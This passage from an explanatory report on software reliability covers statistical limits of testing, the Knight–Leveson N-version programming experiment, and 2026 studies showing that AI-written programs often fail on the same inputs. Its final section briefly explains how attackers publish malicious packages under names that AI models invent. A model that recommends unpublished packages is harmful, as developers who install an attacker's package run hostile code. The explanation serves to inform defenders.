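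Cheaper computing has made very long tests more practical since then. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which looks back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue that faster simulation shifts the doubt to the testing equipment and the test oracle. An oracle built on the same misunderstanding as the program will accept the same wrong answer however many tests are run. How much a developer can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence required. Littlewood and Strigini also reject the idea, which others had attributed to them, that testing has a fixed numerical limit for all systems.

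A generator's past success can supply only part of the missing confidence. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has met its reliability requirement in all *n* of its previous uses. If we start out knowing nothing about its success rate, the probability that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After 100 successes that is 99 percent, but by the same reasoning the chance that the next 100 products *all* succeed is only 50 percent. The calculation also assumes that the uses are independent and that each is known to have succeeded. Passing 1,000 tests does not establish such a success when the reliability requirement is extremely strict.

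### Inferring safety from earlier use

Operating a system can supply more evidence. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) studies developers who put a system to limited use and expand that use as safe experience accumulates, with self-driving cars as the main example. To show with 95 percent confidence that such cars cause no more deaths per mile than the average American driver, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. This figure comes from applying the 3/*k* rule to a rate of about one death in 100 million miles. Strigini (2021) calculates that 100 vehicles driving continuously at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

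Bishop and colleagues therefore ask the more modest question of how much longer the system can operate before the chance of an accident exceeds an acceptable level. They call this period a confidence horizon. It lengthens with safe operation, but a growing fleet uses it up faster. Littlewood and Strigini's formula can be used to illustrate this. Suppose the company releases five programs, which run for 180 days without a failure, or 900 program-days. For a flaw that all its programs share, the formula gives a 90 percent chance of another 100 program-days without a failure. Five programs would reach that horizon in 20 days, while 100 programs would reach it in one day.

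Instead of this formula, Bishop and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states only a few beliefs and the method derives the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with those beliefs and the evidence. The pessimism matters because a small doubt can account for most of the risk. Strigini (2025) points out that if the probability of failure is 10⁻⁷ with 90 percent confidence but might otherwise be 10⁻², the overall probability is about 10⁻³. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases in which assessments made before operation were badly wrong.

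Suppose an assessor is 90 percent sure that a flaw is absent and has no view on how often it would cause failures if present. After *n* clean trials, the most pessimistic assumption is a failure rate of about 1/*n*, because a much higher rate would probably have produced a failure already and a much lower one would make a future failure less likely. The chance of a failure next time is then about 0.04/*n*. For a flaw that would affect all 100 of the company's programs, *n* is 100,000 if the trials were independent, so the chance that all the programs fail in the next round is one in 2.5 million. If the trials had all reused the same 1,000 inputs, *n* would be only 1,000 and the chance would be one in 25,000.

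Evidence about one release of an AI model may not apply to the next. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods for using a self-driving system's record of safe operation as evidence about a changed version, assuming the change is an improvement. An AI model that is better on average may still introduce new recurring flaws, so a company would need to justify that assumption for the flaws that concern it.

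These calculations assume that successive uses are independent and have the same probability of failure. That assumption is doubtful when a condition affects every program on the same night. If the company's first five programs run from April to the end of September, their 900 clean program-days include no clock change, so they provide no evidence about how the programs handle one. Gradual release still limits the damage. If only those five are in use when the clocks go back, at most five programs fail, and the company can correct the other 95 before releasing them.

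## Experiments with programs written by people

The models and the trial calculations both require an estimate of how strongly the failures of real programs depend on each other. The first measurements came from research on N-version programming, which Chen and Avizienis proposed in the late 1970s, before anyone had properly tested whether separately written programs fail independently.

The idea comes from hardware, where engineers run three copies of a circuit and take the majority output, so that one worn-out copy does no harm. Identical copies of a program would all have the same flaws, so Chen and Avizienis proposed that separate teams write the versions from one specification, without discussing their work. The specification also fixes the data formats and the points at which the versions compare results.

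*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) recounts that advocates of the method expected large savings. They thought back-to-back testing would save most of the work of checking outputs, and that each version could be less reliable than a program that had to work alone. One proposal was to buy versions by mail order from hobbyist programmers. Some systems already relied on pairs of programs. Swedish State Railways used two to control signals around Gothenburg, and turned the lights red whenever the two disagreed. Such a system is safe unless both programs make the same dangerous mistake at once.

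Early evidence could not establish how rare shared errors are. In two experiments, the researchers accepted any output on which both versions agreed, so they would have missed any error the two versions shared. Other researchers had found shared faults, and one reported them in about half of the European systems that used redundant software. But nobody had designed an experiment to test whether versions fail independently.

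### The Knight–Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson had students write 27 programs, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. The students all worked from the missile interceptor specification that Ron and colleagues gave to AI agents forty years later. Knight and Leveson had rewritten it to remove ambiguities found during an earlier experiment. They told the students not to discuss the project, answered questions by email, and sent any correction to the specification to everyone. Each student also received 15 worked examples and a function for comparing numbers with limited precision.

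Each finished program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests. The researchers used separate sets because a common set might have filtered the same faults out of every program. This procedure is close to the separate trials that the company gives its artifacts. It is also unlikely to have caused the dependence that the researchers later found, because in Popov and Littlewood's model, joint failures are on average at least as frequent when all versions get the same tests as when each gets its own.

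The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs. Each program had to produce 241 results per input, and the researchers counted a failure if the program crashed or if any result differed from the reference program's. They estimated that a million unusual radar events, at one every ten minutes, would represent about twenty years of operation.

Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9 percent of inputs. The worst failed 9,656 times, on about 1 percent of inputs. A program with that failure rate has a 14 percent chance of passing 200 random tests, so it probably passed by luck.

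To test independence, the researchers calculated how often programs with these failure rates would fail together by chance. If program *i* fails with probability *p*ᵢ, the probabilities that none fails on a given input and that exactly one does are

*P*₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₂₇)

*P*₁ = *P*₀ [*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂/(1 − *p*₂) + … + *p*₂₇/(1 − *p*₂₇)]

If the programs failed independently, two or more would fail on the same input with probability 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁, or about 126 times in a million inputs. The actual number was 1,255. The standard deviation under independence is about 11, so the result was about 100 standard deviations too high. A gap of 2.33 standard deviations would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 percent level.

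The excess is even larger for bigger groups. Three or more programs failed together on 704 inputs, whereas independent failures at the same rates would produce fewer than one such input. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed.

Shared teaching does not explain the result. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of the same inputs. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been 0.3. Every fault that several programs had in common appeared in programs from both universities.

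### What the shared faults were

The 27 programs contained 45 faults, and about half of these involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. In exact arithmetic this makes no difference, but the cosine changes very slowly for angles near zero. The cosines of 0.01 and 0.02 degrees differ by less than one part in ten million, so a comparison with limited precision can treat the angles as equal. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but it made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times.

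Another shared mistake behaved differently. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked only one of these cases. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another only 37 times, because the surrounding code differed. But whenever the second program failed, the first failed too. It is therefore hard to predict how often two programs will fail together just from knowing that they contain the same mistake.

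Different mistakes can also make programs fail on the same input. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, found that some students had made equivalent logical errors, but that apparently different errors also led to correlated failures. They attribute this to special cases that cause difficulty in several parts of the solution. Two students can then make unrelated mistakes, in unrelated parts of their programs, that the same unusual input exposes. *Software reliability experiments data analysis and investigation*, which covers twenty programs from another experiment, likewise found that both conceptually related and unrelated errors can cause coincident failures. A company that searched its artifacts only for repeated mistakes would miss different mistakes that cause failures on the same input.

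Knight and Leveson did not think any of the shared faults came from the specification. Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures of AI-written programs to hard or ambiguous parts of the same specification. The two sets of programs did not fail in all the same places, so both accounts may be right. Still, revising a specification once evidently doesn't remove every source of error in it.

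Ammann and Knight mapped the inputs that triggered individual faults in the students' programs, as reported in Knight (1987), *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*. They varied two of a program's inputs across a grid and held the others fixed. The failures formed solid patches in which the program failed at every point they tried. The patches differed so much in size that one showed up on a grid with steps of 0.2, while another needed steps of one millionth. Random tests soon land in a large patch but have almost no chance of hitting a tiny one.

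Ammann and Knight used this to propose a remedy that needs only one program. If a check rejects the program's output, the system moves each radar point by a tiny amount, within the radar's margin of error, and runs the program again. The new input may then fall outside the patch. Larger moves left the patch more often, and success varied widely from fault to fault. The approach could help against a mistake that a generator makes every time, when a second program from the same generator would not help. It works only if a small change to the input leaves the right answer unchanged and a check can recognise a wrong output. It would not fix the payroll program's error, because every shift that spans the clock change is affected.

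### The dispute over method

Avizienis and his former students Kelly, Lyu and Joseph argued that the experiment had tested careless programming, not N-version programming. They pointed out that each student had worked alone on a class project from a specification of only six pages, with no prescribed development method. Joseph considered 200 acceptance tests far too few. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance.

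They also pointed to their own results from an experiment by UCLA and Honeywell, in which paid teams of two spent twelve weeks writing six versions of a program from a 64-page specification. The researchers removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical. They found eleven more afterwards, including one further identical pair.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson quote these objections and answer them one by one. They mainly argue that counting identical faults does not test independence, since different faults can cause coincident failures. The UCLA–Honeywell researchers had published no failure rates, so nobody could tell whether their versions failed independently. Knight and Leveson also compare five experiments, including two earlier ones at UCLA by Chen and Kelly and one that NASA ran with four universities.

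| Experiment | Programs | Inputs in simulated use | Failure rate, one program | Failure rate, three programs voting | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | 7 | 32 | not reported | 0.10 | not tested |
| Kelly | 18 | 100 | 0.27 | 0.20 | not tested |
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 1,000,000 | 0.0007 | 0.00004 | rejected |
| NASA | 20 | 921,000 | 0.006 | 0.0002 | rejected |
| UCLA–Honeywell | 6 | 1,000 | not reported | not reported | not tested |

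These figures show that the students' programs were not unusually bad. Kelly's failure rates are not strictly comparable, however, because his inputs may have been deliberately difficult, as the reply concedes. The reply also argues that the UCLA–Honeywell specification was long because it prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which left the teams little room to differ. Although the participants were students, one at Irvine had more than ten years of professional experience, and that person's program still had failures that correlated with those in the program of a Virginia student who had no such experience.

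Joseph objected that the whole system has not failed when two of three versions give different wrong answers, because the voter finds no majority and can raise an alarm. Knight and Leveson replied that a program that produces no output when it should has also failed. Which view is right depends on the application, since signals can turn red when programs disagree, but an aircraft in flight still needs an answer. The distinction made no difference in this experiment, because voting separately on each of the 241 results gave the same outcome.

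The best evidence against the critics is the NASA experiment, reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Its development process closely resembled the one at UCLA, and Kelly took part, yet the researchers again rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently. The development process may still matter. To measure its effect, someone would have to develop versions of the same program under two different processes and compare the joint failures, which nobody had done by 1990.

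It is less clear whether more testing would have helped. Shimeall and Leveson studied eight versions of another program and found that extensive testing was unlikely to reveal the faults behind correlated failures. The UCLA–Honeywell figures are consistent with this, since identical faults made up 2 of the 82 that the researchers removed before acceptance but 2 of the 11 that they found later. These numbers are very small, though, and testing easily caught most of the shared faults in the twenty programs described earlier. Testing probably removes the obvious shared faults and leaves the obscure ones.

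In 2005, Cai, Lyu and Vouk reported few coincident failures among versions that teams developed under a stricter process. This supports the critics' view that the process matters, but a low count does not establish independence. When programs seldom fail, even a few shared failures can be more than independence would predict.

### Benefits without independence

Extra versions can still be useful when their failures are not independent, as Knight and Leveson said at the time. In their published counts, a single program failed on an average of 702 inputs per million. Across all 2,925 possible groups of three, a majority failed on about 37 per million, a nineteenfold improvement. If failures had been independent, the figure would have been about 1 per million, an improvement of more than 600 times, so an engineer who assumed independence would have expected voting to work about thirty times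 better than it did.

Part of the improvement came from outvoting the worst program, which accounted for half of all the failures. Eight of the 27 programs did better on their own than the average group of three. But all 27 had passed their acceptance tests, so a buyer could not have known which eight to choose, and voting would have protected the buyer from relying on a bad one.

Hatton argued in 1997 that several versions can be worth buying on these terms. A developer with a fixed budget can pay for three ordinary versions or one very good one, and Hatton doubted that any known method could improve a single program as much as voting does. His argument depends on voting continuing to help as the individual versions improve. The benefit varied between experiments. Three-way voting cut the failure rate by a factor of about 30 in the NASA experiment but by less than 1.4 in Kelly's. The benefit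 may also shrink as developers remove the easy failures and leave those that versions share, as in the worked example for the Eckhardt–Lee model.

The other obstacle was cost, since *N* versions cost about *N* times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions much cheaper. This strengthens Hatton's case, though language models also make it cheaper to test a single version thoroughly.

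Twenty-seven programs are too few to estimate the difficulty function. Van der Meulen and Revilla avoided this problem by studying thousands of programs that people had submitted to an online programming contest. But contest problems are very small, so the results may not carry over to larger systems.

None of this supports relying on N-version programming for the most demanding requirements, where experiments cannot confirm that versions fail independently. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli consider the other arguments for assuming independence too weak to replace experimental evidence.

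The company's programs do different jobs, so it cannot use voting across them, and the most relevant result of these experiments is the size of the dependence. The average correlation between the failures of two students' programs was only about 0.02, but among 100 programs with that correlation, the number that fail together would have nearly three times the variance it would have if the failures were independent. The company's programs share a generator but not a specification, so their correlation could be higher or lower.

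## Experiments with programs written by AI models

In the 1980s, an experiment with 27 versions of one program was large. AI models write programs so cheaply that researchers can now collect thousands of versions and choose the model, programming language and prompt that produce each one. Three groups did this in 2026. All three found that AI-written programs tend to fail on the same inputs, but they disagreed about how much an extra version helps.

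| Study | Task | Who wrote the programs | Programs | Tests | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ron and colleagues | The 1986 interceptor specification | 23 models in 5 agent systems | 48 | 1,000,000 random inputs | Majority of three |
| Nogueira and colleagues | 224 contest problems | 12 models | Up to 900 per problem | About 31 per problem | Majority of three or five |
| Almeida and colleagues | 3 contest problems | 14 models, and people | 40,500 by AI, 19,070 by people | 5,000, 5,000 and 99 | 1-out-of-2 system |

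### The interceptor experiment repeated

Ron and colleagues closely followed the 1986 procedure and gave each agent the same material as the students, with no hint about which algorithm to use. Each of the 23 models made one attempt in Pascal, one in Python and one in Rust, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the acceptance tests. All six programs from the Cursor agent passed, but only 8 of 15 from Google's Gemini agent did. Python programs passed more often (18 of 23) than Pascal programs (13 of 23).

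On the million further inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened about 115 times. The observed number is 3.7 times the expected number, compared with ten times in 1986, but this comparison understates how strongly the AI-written programs' failures are correlated. One of the 48 programs failed 10,469 times, often enough to account for about 85 of the 115 coincidences expected by chance. Without it, the expected number drops to about 31, while the observed number stays above 400.

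A count of inputs also doesn't show how many programs failed on each one. The published totals for pairs and groups of three are consistent with 18 of the 21 faulty programs failing on the same 419 inputs, and 16 of those 18 failing on no others. Four of the 16 were in Pascal, four in Python and eight in Rust. (This pattern is calculated from the totals. Ron and colleagues do not give the figure of 18.) In 1986 no input caused more than 8 of the 27 programs to fail, and only two inputs caused as many as 8 to fail. The average correlation is about 0.15 here, compared with 0.02 for the students' programs by the same calculation. Among 100 programs with a correlation of 0.15, the variance of the number failing together would be about fifteen times what it would be if the programs failed independently.

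The obvious cause is the wrong-circle mistake, which can look reasonable. For example, a Pascal program by Claude Sonnet 4.5 sensibly checks that no two of the three points are further apart than the given circle's diameter, but then computes the circle through all three.

A program that fails 419 times in a million passes 200 random tests 92 percent of the time. The acceptance screen therefore had little chance of catching the fault in any one program. Separate sets of tests for 18 such programs would have exposed it in at least one of them about 78 percent of the time.

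Programs can fail identically on one set of inputs without having identical code. Shape of Code's *A model of fault experiences for a single functionality program* (2026) describes a rerun with a slightly different collection of the programs, in which 14 made 421 errors each on the original inputs. Two of the 14, one written by Claude Haiku 4.5 in Rust and one by GPT-5.1-Codex in Pascal, were then run on five new sets of a million inputs. Their error counts were usually slightly different, for example 374 and 372 on one set. The two programs' mistakes are probably not quite the same, but nobody could have detected the difference from the original million inputs.

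### What voting removed

Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 programs and took the majority output of each group. The average number of failures dropped from 387 per million for a single program to 131 for a group, and 11,844 groups never failed. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

The average did improve, but separating the shared fault from everything else changes the picture. The figures below are arithmetic from the same totals.

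| Source of failures | Single program, failures per million | Majority of three, failures per million |
|---|---|---|
| The 419 shared inputs | 157 | 131 |
| All other inputs | 230 | 0.03 |
| Total | 387 | 131 |

Voting removed almost every failure that the programs did not share, but only a sixth of the failures that 18 of them shared. The worst program produced 209 of the 230 unshared failures.

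By arithmetic, 10,296 of the 11,844 groups that never failed contain at least two flawless programs, which outvote the third whatever it does. Diversity, in the sense of faulty programs failing on different inputs, can therefore explain at most the other 1,548. The 5,452 groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures each, so a group in which most programs had the shared fault was no more reliable than a single program with that fault.

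Voting still protects against a bad program that has passed the acceptance tests, and no group failed more than 419 times. But the same arrangement improved the students' 1986 programs nineteenfold and the AI-written programs only threefold. The faults in the students' programs were spread over more kinds of mistake, so a majority vote could correct more of them.

### Many models on many problems

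Ron and colleagues kept one program for each combination of agent, model and language, so they could not measure how often a model repeats its own mistake on the same request. Nogueira and colleagues had each of twelve models write five programs for every combination of five languages and three prompts. They started with 1,651 contest problems and dropped those that were too hard or too easy for the models, those with short solutions, and six with more than one right answer. They then discarded the 41 percent of programs that failed at least one of three basic tests.

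Each of the remaining 224 problems had ten ordinary tests and about 21 edge-case tests, such as the largest input the problem allows. For each pair of faulty programs, the researchers took the number of shared failures, subtracted the number expected under independence (*F*₁*F*₂/*T*), and divided by the standard deviation. Independent failures would give an average score near 0. The actual average was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. Failures overlapped significantly more than chance would explain in 66 percent of pairs on ordinary tests and 72 percent on edge cases.

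Part of the rise in the score on edge cases comes from there being twice as many edge-case tests as ordinary ones. The score equals the usual correlation coefficient multiplied by √(*T* − 1), where *T* is the number of tests, so it grows with more tests even if the correlation stays the same. Converting the average scores back gives a correlation of roughly 0.68 on ordinary tests and 0.77 on edge cases. Both figures also include the effect that Eckhardt and Lee described, because the baseline treats all tests within a category as equally hard. Nogueira and colleagues acknowledge this, and separating the edge cases only partly corrects for it.

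To measure the value of voting, they calculated how much of the gain available under independence a group actually achieved:

effectiveness = (reliability with voting − average reliability of the members) / (reliability if failures were independent − average reliability of the members)

Average effectiveness over all groups was 0.43 for three programs and 0.44 for five, so the groups achieved less than half of the possible gain, and adding versions hardly changed that fraction. Reliability rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. Groups from one model were less effective but, oddly, more reliable.

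| Group | Reliability, three programs | Effectiveness, three programs | Reliability, five programs | Effectiveness, five programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All from one model | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| From different models | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.44 |

Groups of programs from a single model have higher average reliability than mixed groups because the basic tests eliminate more programs from weak models than from strong ones. Suppose that, on some problem, 75 programs from a strong model survive and 25 from a weak one. The strong model has three times as many programs, but they form 29 times as many groups of three and 325 times as many groups of five. The same-model average therefore mostly describes the strongest models, and increasingly so as the groups grow. Effectiveness compares each group with its own members, so it largely avoids this distortion. By that measure, all twelve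 models gained more from adding programs from other models than from adding more of their own.

The strength of the models also matters more than their diversity when the aim is the most reliable program. The best pairing, GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-OSS, reached a reliability of 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98. Tunctürk and Papadopoulos (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, found a similar result for extracting chemical-hazard statements from text. A vote among three models protected against the weakest model but did not clearly beat the best. If the component that counts the votes failed 5 percent of the time, the vote would lose most of its advantage over the middle model.

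Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs written for fifteen problems to find their errors. One problem asks whether equal values on a grid connect to each other. Thirty-four faulty programs failed it in 16 different patterns, but most had made the same basic error of using totals, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged. Two models wrote half of the 34. In another problem, 254 programs used a slow method where a fast one exists and ran out of time on large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of them, and the strongest models wrote none. Faults of this kind are concentrated in particular generators, so a company using one of those four would encounter this one far more often than the average suggests.

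### Pairs of programs by people and by AI

Almeida and colleagues studied two-program systems that fail only if both programs fail. Their three tasks come from an online programming contest, which also supplied thousands of programs that people had submitted years before AI models could write code. In the first, 3n+1, a program applies a simple rule to every number in a range and reports the longest sequence that results. In Factovisors it decides whether one number divides the factorial of another, and in Factors and Factorials it lists the prime factors of a factorial.

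These experiments measure the gain from a second program as the average failure probability of one program divided by that of a pair. If the programs fail independently, each with probability *p*, this ratio is 1/*p*, so a measured gain means little unless it is compared with 1/*p*.

| Task | Failure rate of one program | Two by people | Two by AI | One of each | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
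| 3n+1 | 10⁻⁴ | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
| Factovisors | 10⁻⁵ | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |
| Factors and Factorials | 10⁻⁵ | 2,093 | 1,206 | not stated | 100,000 |

Pairs with one human and one AI author usually did best. In Factovisors, such a pair failed 407 times less often than a single program. If the two programs had failed independently, the pair would have failed 100,000 times less often than a single program, so joint failures were still about 250 times as frequent as they would be under independence. In 3n+1, the mixed pairs came much closer to independence.

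The full gain comes from always pairing a human program with an AI program. When the researchers drew two programs at random from a pool of all those written for 3n+1, the gain was 561, less than a tenth as large. Many random pairs consist of two human programs, which tend to fail together.

The tests for 3n+1 show part of the reason. On 3,725 of the 5,000 tests, programs by people failed about 43 percent of the time and programs by commercial AI models about 2.5 percent. Each test gives two numbers as the ends of the range, the first between 1 and 100 and the second between 1 and 50. Exactly 3,725 of the 5,000 possible combinations have the larger number first. Many people apparently assumed that the smaller number would always come first, and the commercial models did not. This is a real difference between the two kinds of author, but the models may have learned from old discussions of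 this problem that the larger number can come first. A new specification would have no such discussions. Almeida and colleagues say they cannot rule out that the models had seen them.

#### Gains above independence

A few gains exceed what independent failures would give. In 3n+1, pairing an AI-written C++ program with an AI-written Java program gave a gain of 44,378 at a failure rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, where independent failures would give 20,000. Pairing human-written programs with programs from locally run models gave a gain of more than 2.9 million at a failure rate of 10⁻⁵, compared with 100,000 under independence.

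These values are fragile because of how the researchers obtain such low failure rates. They discard the worst programs from a pool until the average failure rate of the rest reaches the target. With 5,000 tests, a program that fails one test has a failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, so an average of 10⁻⁵ means that at most one program in twenty still fails any test. If those programs all fail the same test, the gain from adding a second program from the same pool is only 20. If their failures are spread evenly over all the tests, the gain is 100,000. If two pools have their remaining failures on different tests, a pair with one program from each pool never fails, and the gain is infinite. A very large gain may therefore reflect which tests the few remaining faulty programs happened to fail.

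Almeida and colleagues advise caution at these extremes, where one remaining type of fault can dominate. They call the figure of 2.9 million deceptive because the local models fail at random and the human program provides nearly all the reliability. Random failures alone would only bring the gain up to the value expected under independence if both pools fail equally often, so part of the gain probably comes from the last few failures in each pool happening not to overlap. They trust commercial models more as partners for human programs. In Factovisors at 10⁻⁵, commercial models gave a gain of 1,251, compared with 167 for local models.

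The result may also be hard to use because the human programs date from before AI assistance, and people now write much of their code with the same models that would supply the second version. Campos (2026), a co-author of both this study and the one on 224 problems, asks how much purely human code anyone still writes. He presents the conclusions of his talk, *Revisiting Software Diversity with LLMs*, as provisional.

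### Changing the model, the language or the prompt

A company that wants its programs to fail on different inputs can change the model, the language or the instructions. Changing the model helps most. In the results on 224 problems, it raised the effectiveness of three-way voting from 0.27 to 0.44. The gain depends on which models are paired. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose failures overlapped least, reached 0.59 with three programs and 0.69 with five. For one pair of weak models, voting among five programs was less reliable than the pair's average member.

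The interceptor experiment gives less reason for confidence. Among pairs of faulty programs from the same agent, 65 percent failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55 percent of pairs from different agents. Many models make a mistake as natural as the wrong circle. All 11 admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex were free of errors, which no other agent achieved. However, the slightly different collection that Shape of Code examined includes one Codex program with the familiar 421 errors and another with about 10,000.

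It is unclear whether different models will fail more or less alike as they improve. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the opposite for answers to test questions. Programs written by the same stronger model still failed alike. On edge cases, the gap between same-model and cross-model overlap was widest for GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini, two of the strongest models.

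The studies disagree most about the effect of programming language. Changing the language raised the effectiveness of voting only from 0.37 to 0.44 in the 224 problems, and the same 419 failures appeared in Pascal, Python and Rust. Yet the C++ and Java programs for 3n+1 hardly ever failed together. These results may be consistent if the benefit depends on the kind of mistake. A wrong idea about geometry persists in any language, whereas a number too large for its storage or an array too large for its allocated memory causes a failure only in some languages. Both kinds of mistake occurred among the contest programs. The 3n+1 result does not hold for every problem. For Factovisors at a failure rate of 10⁻⁴, AI-written C++ and Java programs gained a factor of 349, less than the 817 for human pairs and far below the 10,000 expected if failures were independent.

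Changing the prompt had almost no effect. Nogueira and colleagues compared a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution, which resembles Lohn's suggestion to tell a model to vary its approach. Mixing prompts raised the effectiveness of three-way voting from 0.41 to 0.44, and the failures of programs from different prompts overlapped almost as much as those from the same prompt. The prompt also made little difference to the code itself. In C++, two programs scored about 0.76 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1 if they came from the same model and 0.55 if they came from different models, but changing the prompt moved the score by only 0.02 to 0.03.

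Higher temperatures also produced more broken programs. In Factovisors, the number of usable programs fell from 3,723 at the lowest temperature to 1,964 at the highest, while the gain from pairing two AI programs rose to 4.7. (These gains are far smaller than those in the table because the pools still contained their unreliable programs.) Pairing an AI program with a human one gave a gain of about 15 at every temperature, more than pairing two AI programs gave at any of them.

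### Comparing the designs

The three experiments detect different sorts of failure. Ron and colleagues used a million inputs, so they could detect errors that occur once in 100,000 uses, in programs that had already passed a screen much like the company's separate trials. Their result is therefore the closest to the company's concern, that a rare flaw remains after every product has passed. But they used only one specification, and they drew inputs evenly from a large range rather than from real use. They also note that generating the programs again on another day would change the exact counts.

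Nogueira and colleagues had about 31 tests per problem, so a program with any recorded failure failed at least 3 percent of them. An ordinary trial would catch most failures this frequent, but might miss those on edge cases, which may almost never come up in normal use. Their design is good for comparing causes because it varies one factor at a time over many problems. Because they chose problems that models sometimes get wrong, their figures do not show how often AI-written programs fail in general.

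Of the three groups, only Almeida and colleagues collected enough programs per task to estimate the difficulty of each test, and only they had a large set of human-written programs for comparison. But they used just three small, famous problems, which are a narrow basis for general conclusions. They also included any program that passed a single test, a much weaker requirement than any company would set.

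The twelve models in the study of 224 problems include some that were old by 2026, such as Claude 3 Haiku from 2024. The researchers left out the largest systems, partly because of cost. The interceptor experiment used more recent models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. More than half of its programs had no errors, so newer models can write reliable code for this task, but the remaining errors were highly concentrated. The Eckhardt–Lee model predicts this concentration when improvement removes the easy failures first.

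Contest problems have precise specifications and one right answer. Nogueira and colleagues argue that this makes them a best case for independence, so real software should do no better. Clear specifications do remove one source of shared error, but larger programs offer many more places to make different mistakes, and a short problem may have only one or two ways to go wrong. The interceptor program is longer, at around 500 lines, and its failures still came mostly from one place.

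No experiment compared programs that do different jobs. The closest evidence comes from the researchers' reading of faulty programs, which found that certain models repeated the same weak reasoning within a problem. The researchers did not count how often a model made the same mistake on different problems, which is the figure needed to estimate how likely the company's payroll program and door alarm are to share a flaw.

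### Tools that generate variants

Some developers already use AI models to produce variants automatically. *Galápagos* (Ron, Gaspar and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that uses a model to rewrite an existing function several times, in C or in another language. A separate program then tries to prove that each variant gives the same output as the original for every input, and discards any variant it cannot prove equivalent. From 30 functions in real cryptography and multimedia projects, the tool produced 234 proven variants, of which 126 still differed after compilation into machine instructions.

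The method is meant to guard against faults in the compiler, the software that carries out that step. A compiler bug often depends on exactly how the source code is written, so it is unlikely to affect every equivalent variant. If the variants produce different results when they run, the program stops. The method cannot detect a mistake in the original function, because the proof guarantees that every variant reproduces it.

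*PatchyBFT* (Vogel, Berger and Kapitza, 2026) applies a similar idea to services that run as several replicas so that they survive if some replicas fail. With 3*f* + 1 replicas, a suitable protocol can tolerate *f* that behave arbitrarily. But operators usually run the same implementation on every replica, so one bug can make them all fail. The tool has models rewrite individual functions, tests the result, and checks that the compiled code differs. It changed up to 65 percent of the code in the three protocol implementations it was tried on.

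Because this tool relies on tests rather than proof, it can produce variants that are better than the original. In a small trial, the researchers gave models three functions with known flaws without mentioning the flaws, and the rewritten versions had none of them. One of the flaws, which let a replica impersonate another, had never been published, so the models could not have memorized the repair. Requiring a proof of equivalence would have ruled out that repair, since the corrected function behaves differently from the faulty one. However, a rewrite that passes the tests may also contain a new mistake.

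Vogel and colleagues leave open whether variants from different models would fail independently, and check only that the code is different. Different code may guarantee little, since the 34 programs that failed the grid problem did so in only 16 ways. Thomas (2026), in *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, a message to a system safety mailing list, raises the same doubt about a project that produced five implementations of a 23,000-line specification. Several models may share weaknesses, as people with similar training do, and he hopes for more research before anyone calls the technique adequate for safety applications that demand high dependability.

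## Surveys of flaws that recur in AI output and deployed software

The experiments with AI-written programs compared answers to the same task, so they could not show how often a model makes the same mistake in programs that do different jobs. Surveys come closer to measuring this. Researchers collect what models produce for thousands of unrelated requests, or what people have already put online, and look for mistakes that recur. But these programs don't share a set of inputs on which researchers could count coincident failures, so a survey usually measures only how widespread a flaw is.

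### Package names that models invent

Most programs use packages, which are ready-made code that a developer downloads by name from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. AI models sometimes write code that calls for a package nobody has published. On its own, this mistake is easy to catch because the download fails and the program doesn't run. But anyone with an email address can publish a package under an unused name, and neither PyPI nor npm reviews a first upload. If an attacker publishes malicious code under the invented name, the download succeeds and the code runs on the developer's computer. If the package also supplies the functions the program expects, the program may even work when the developer tries it.

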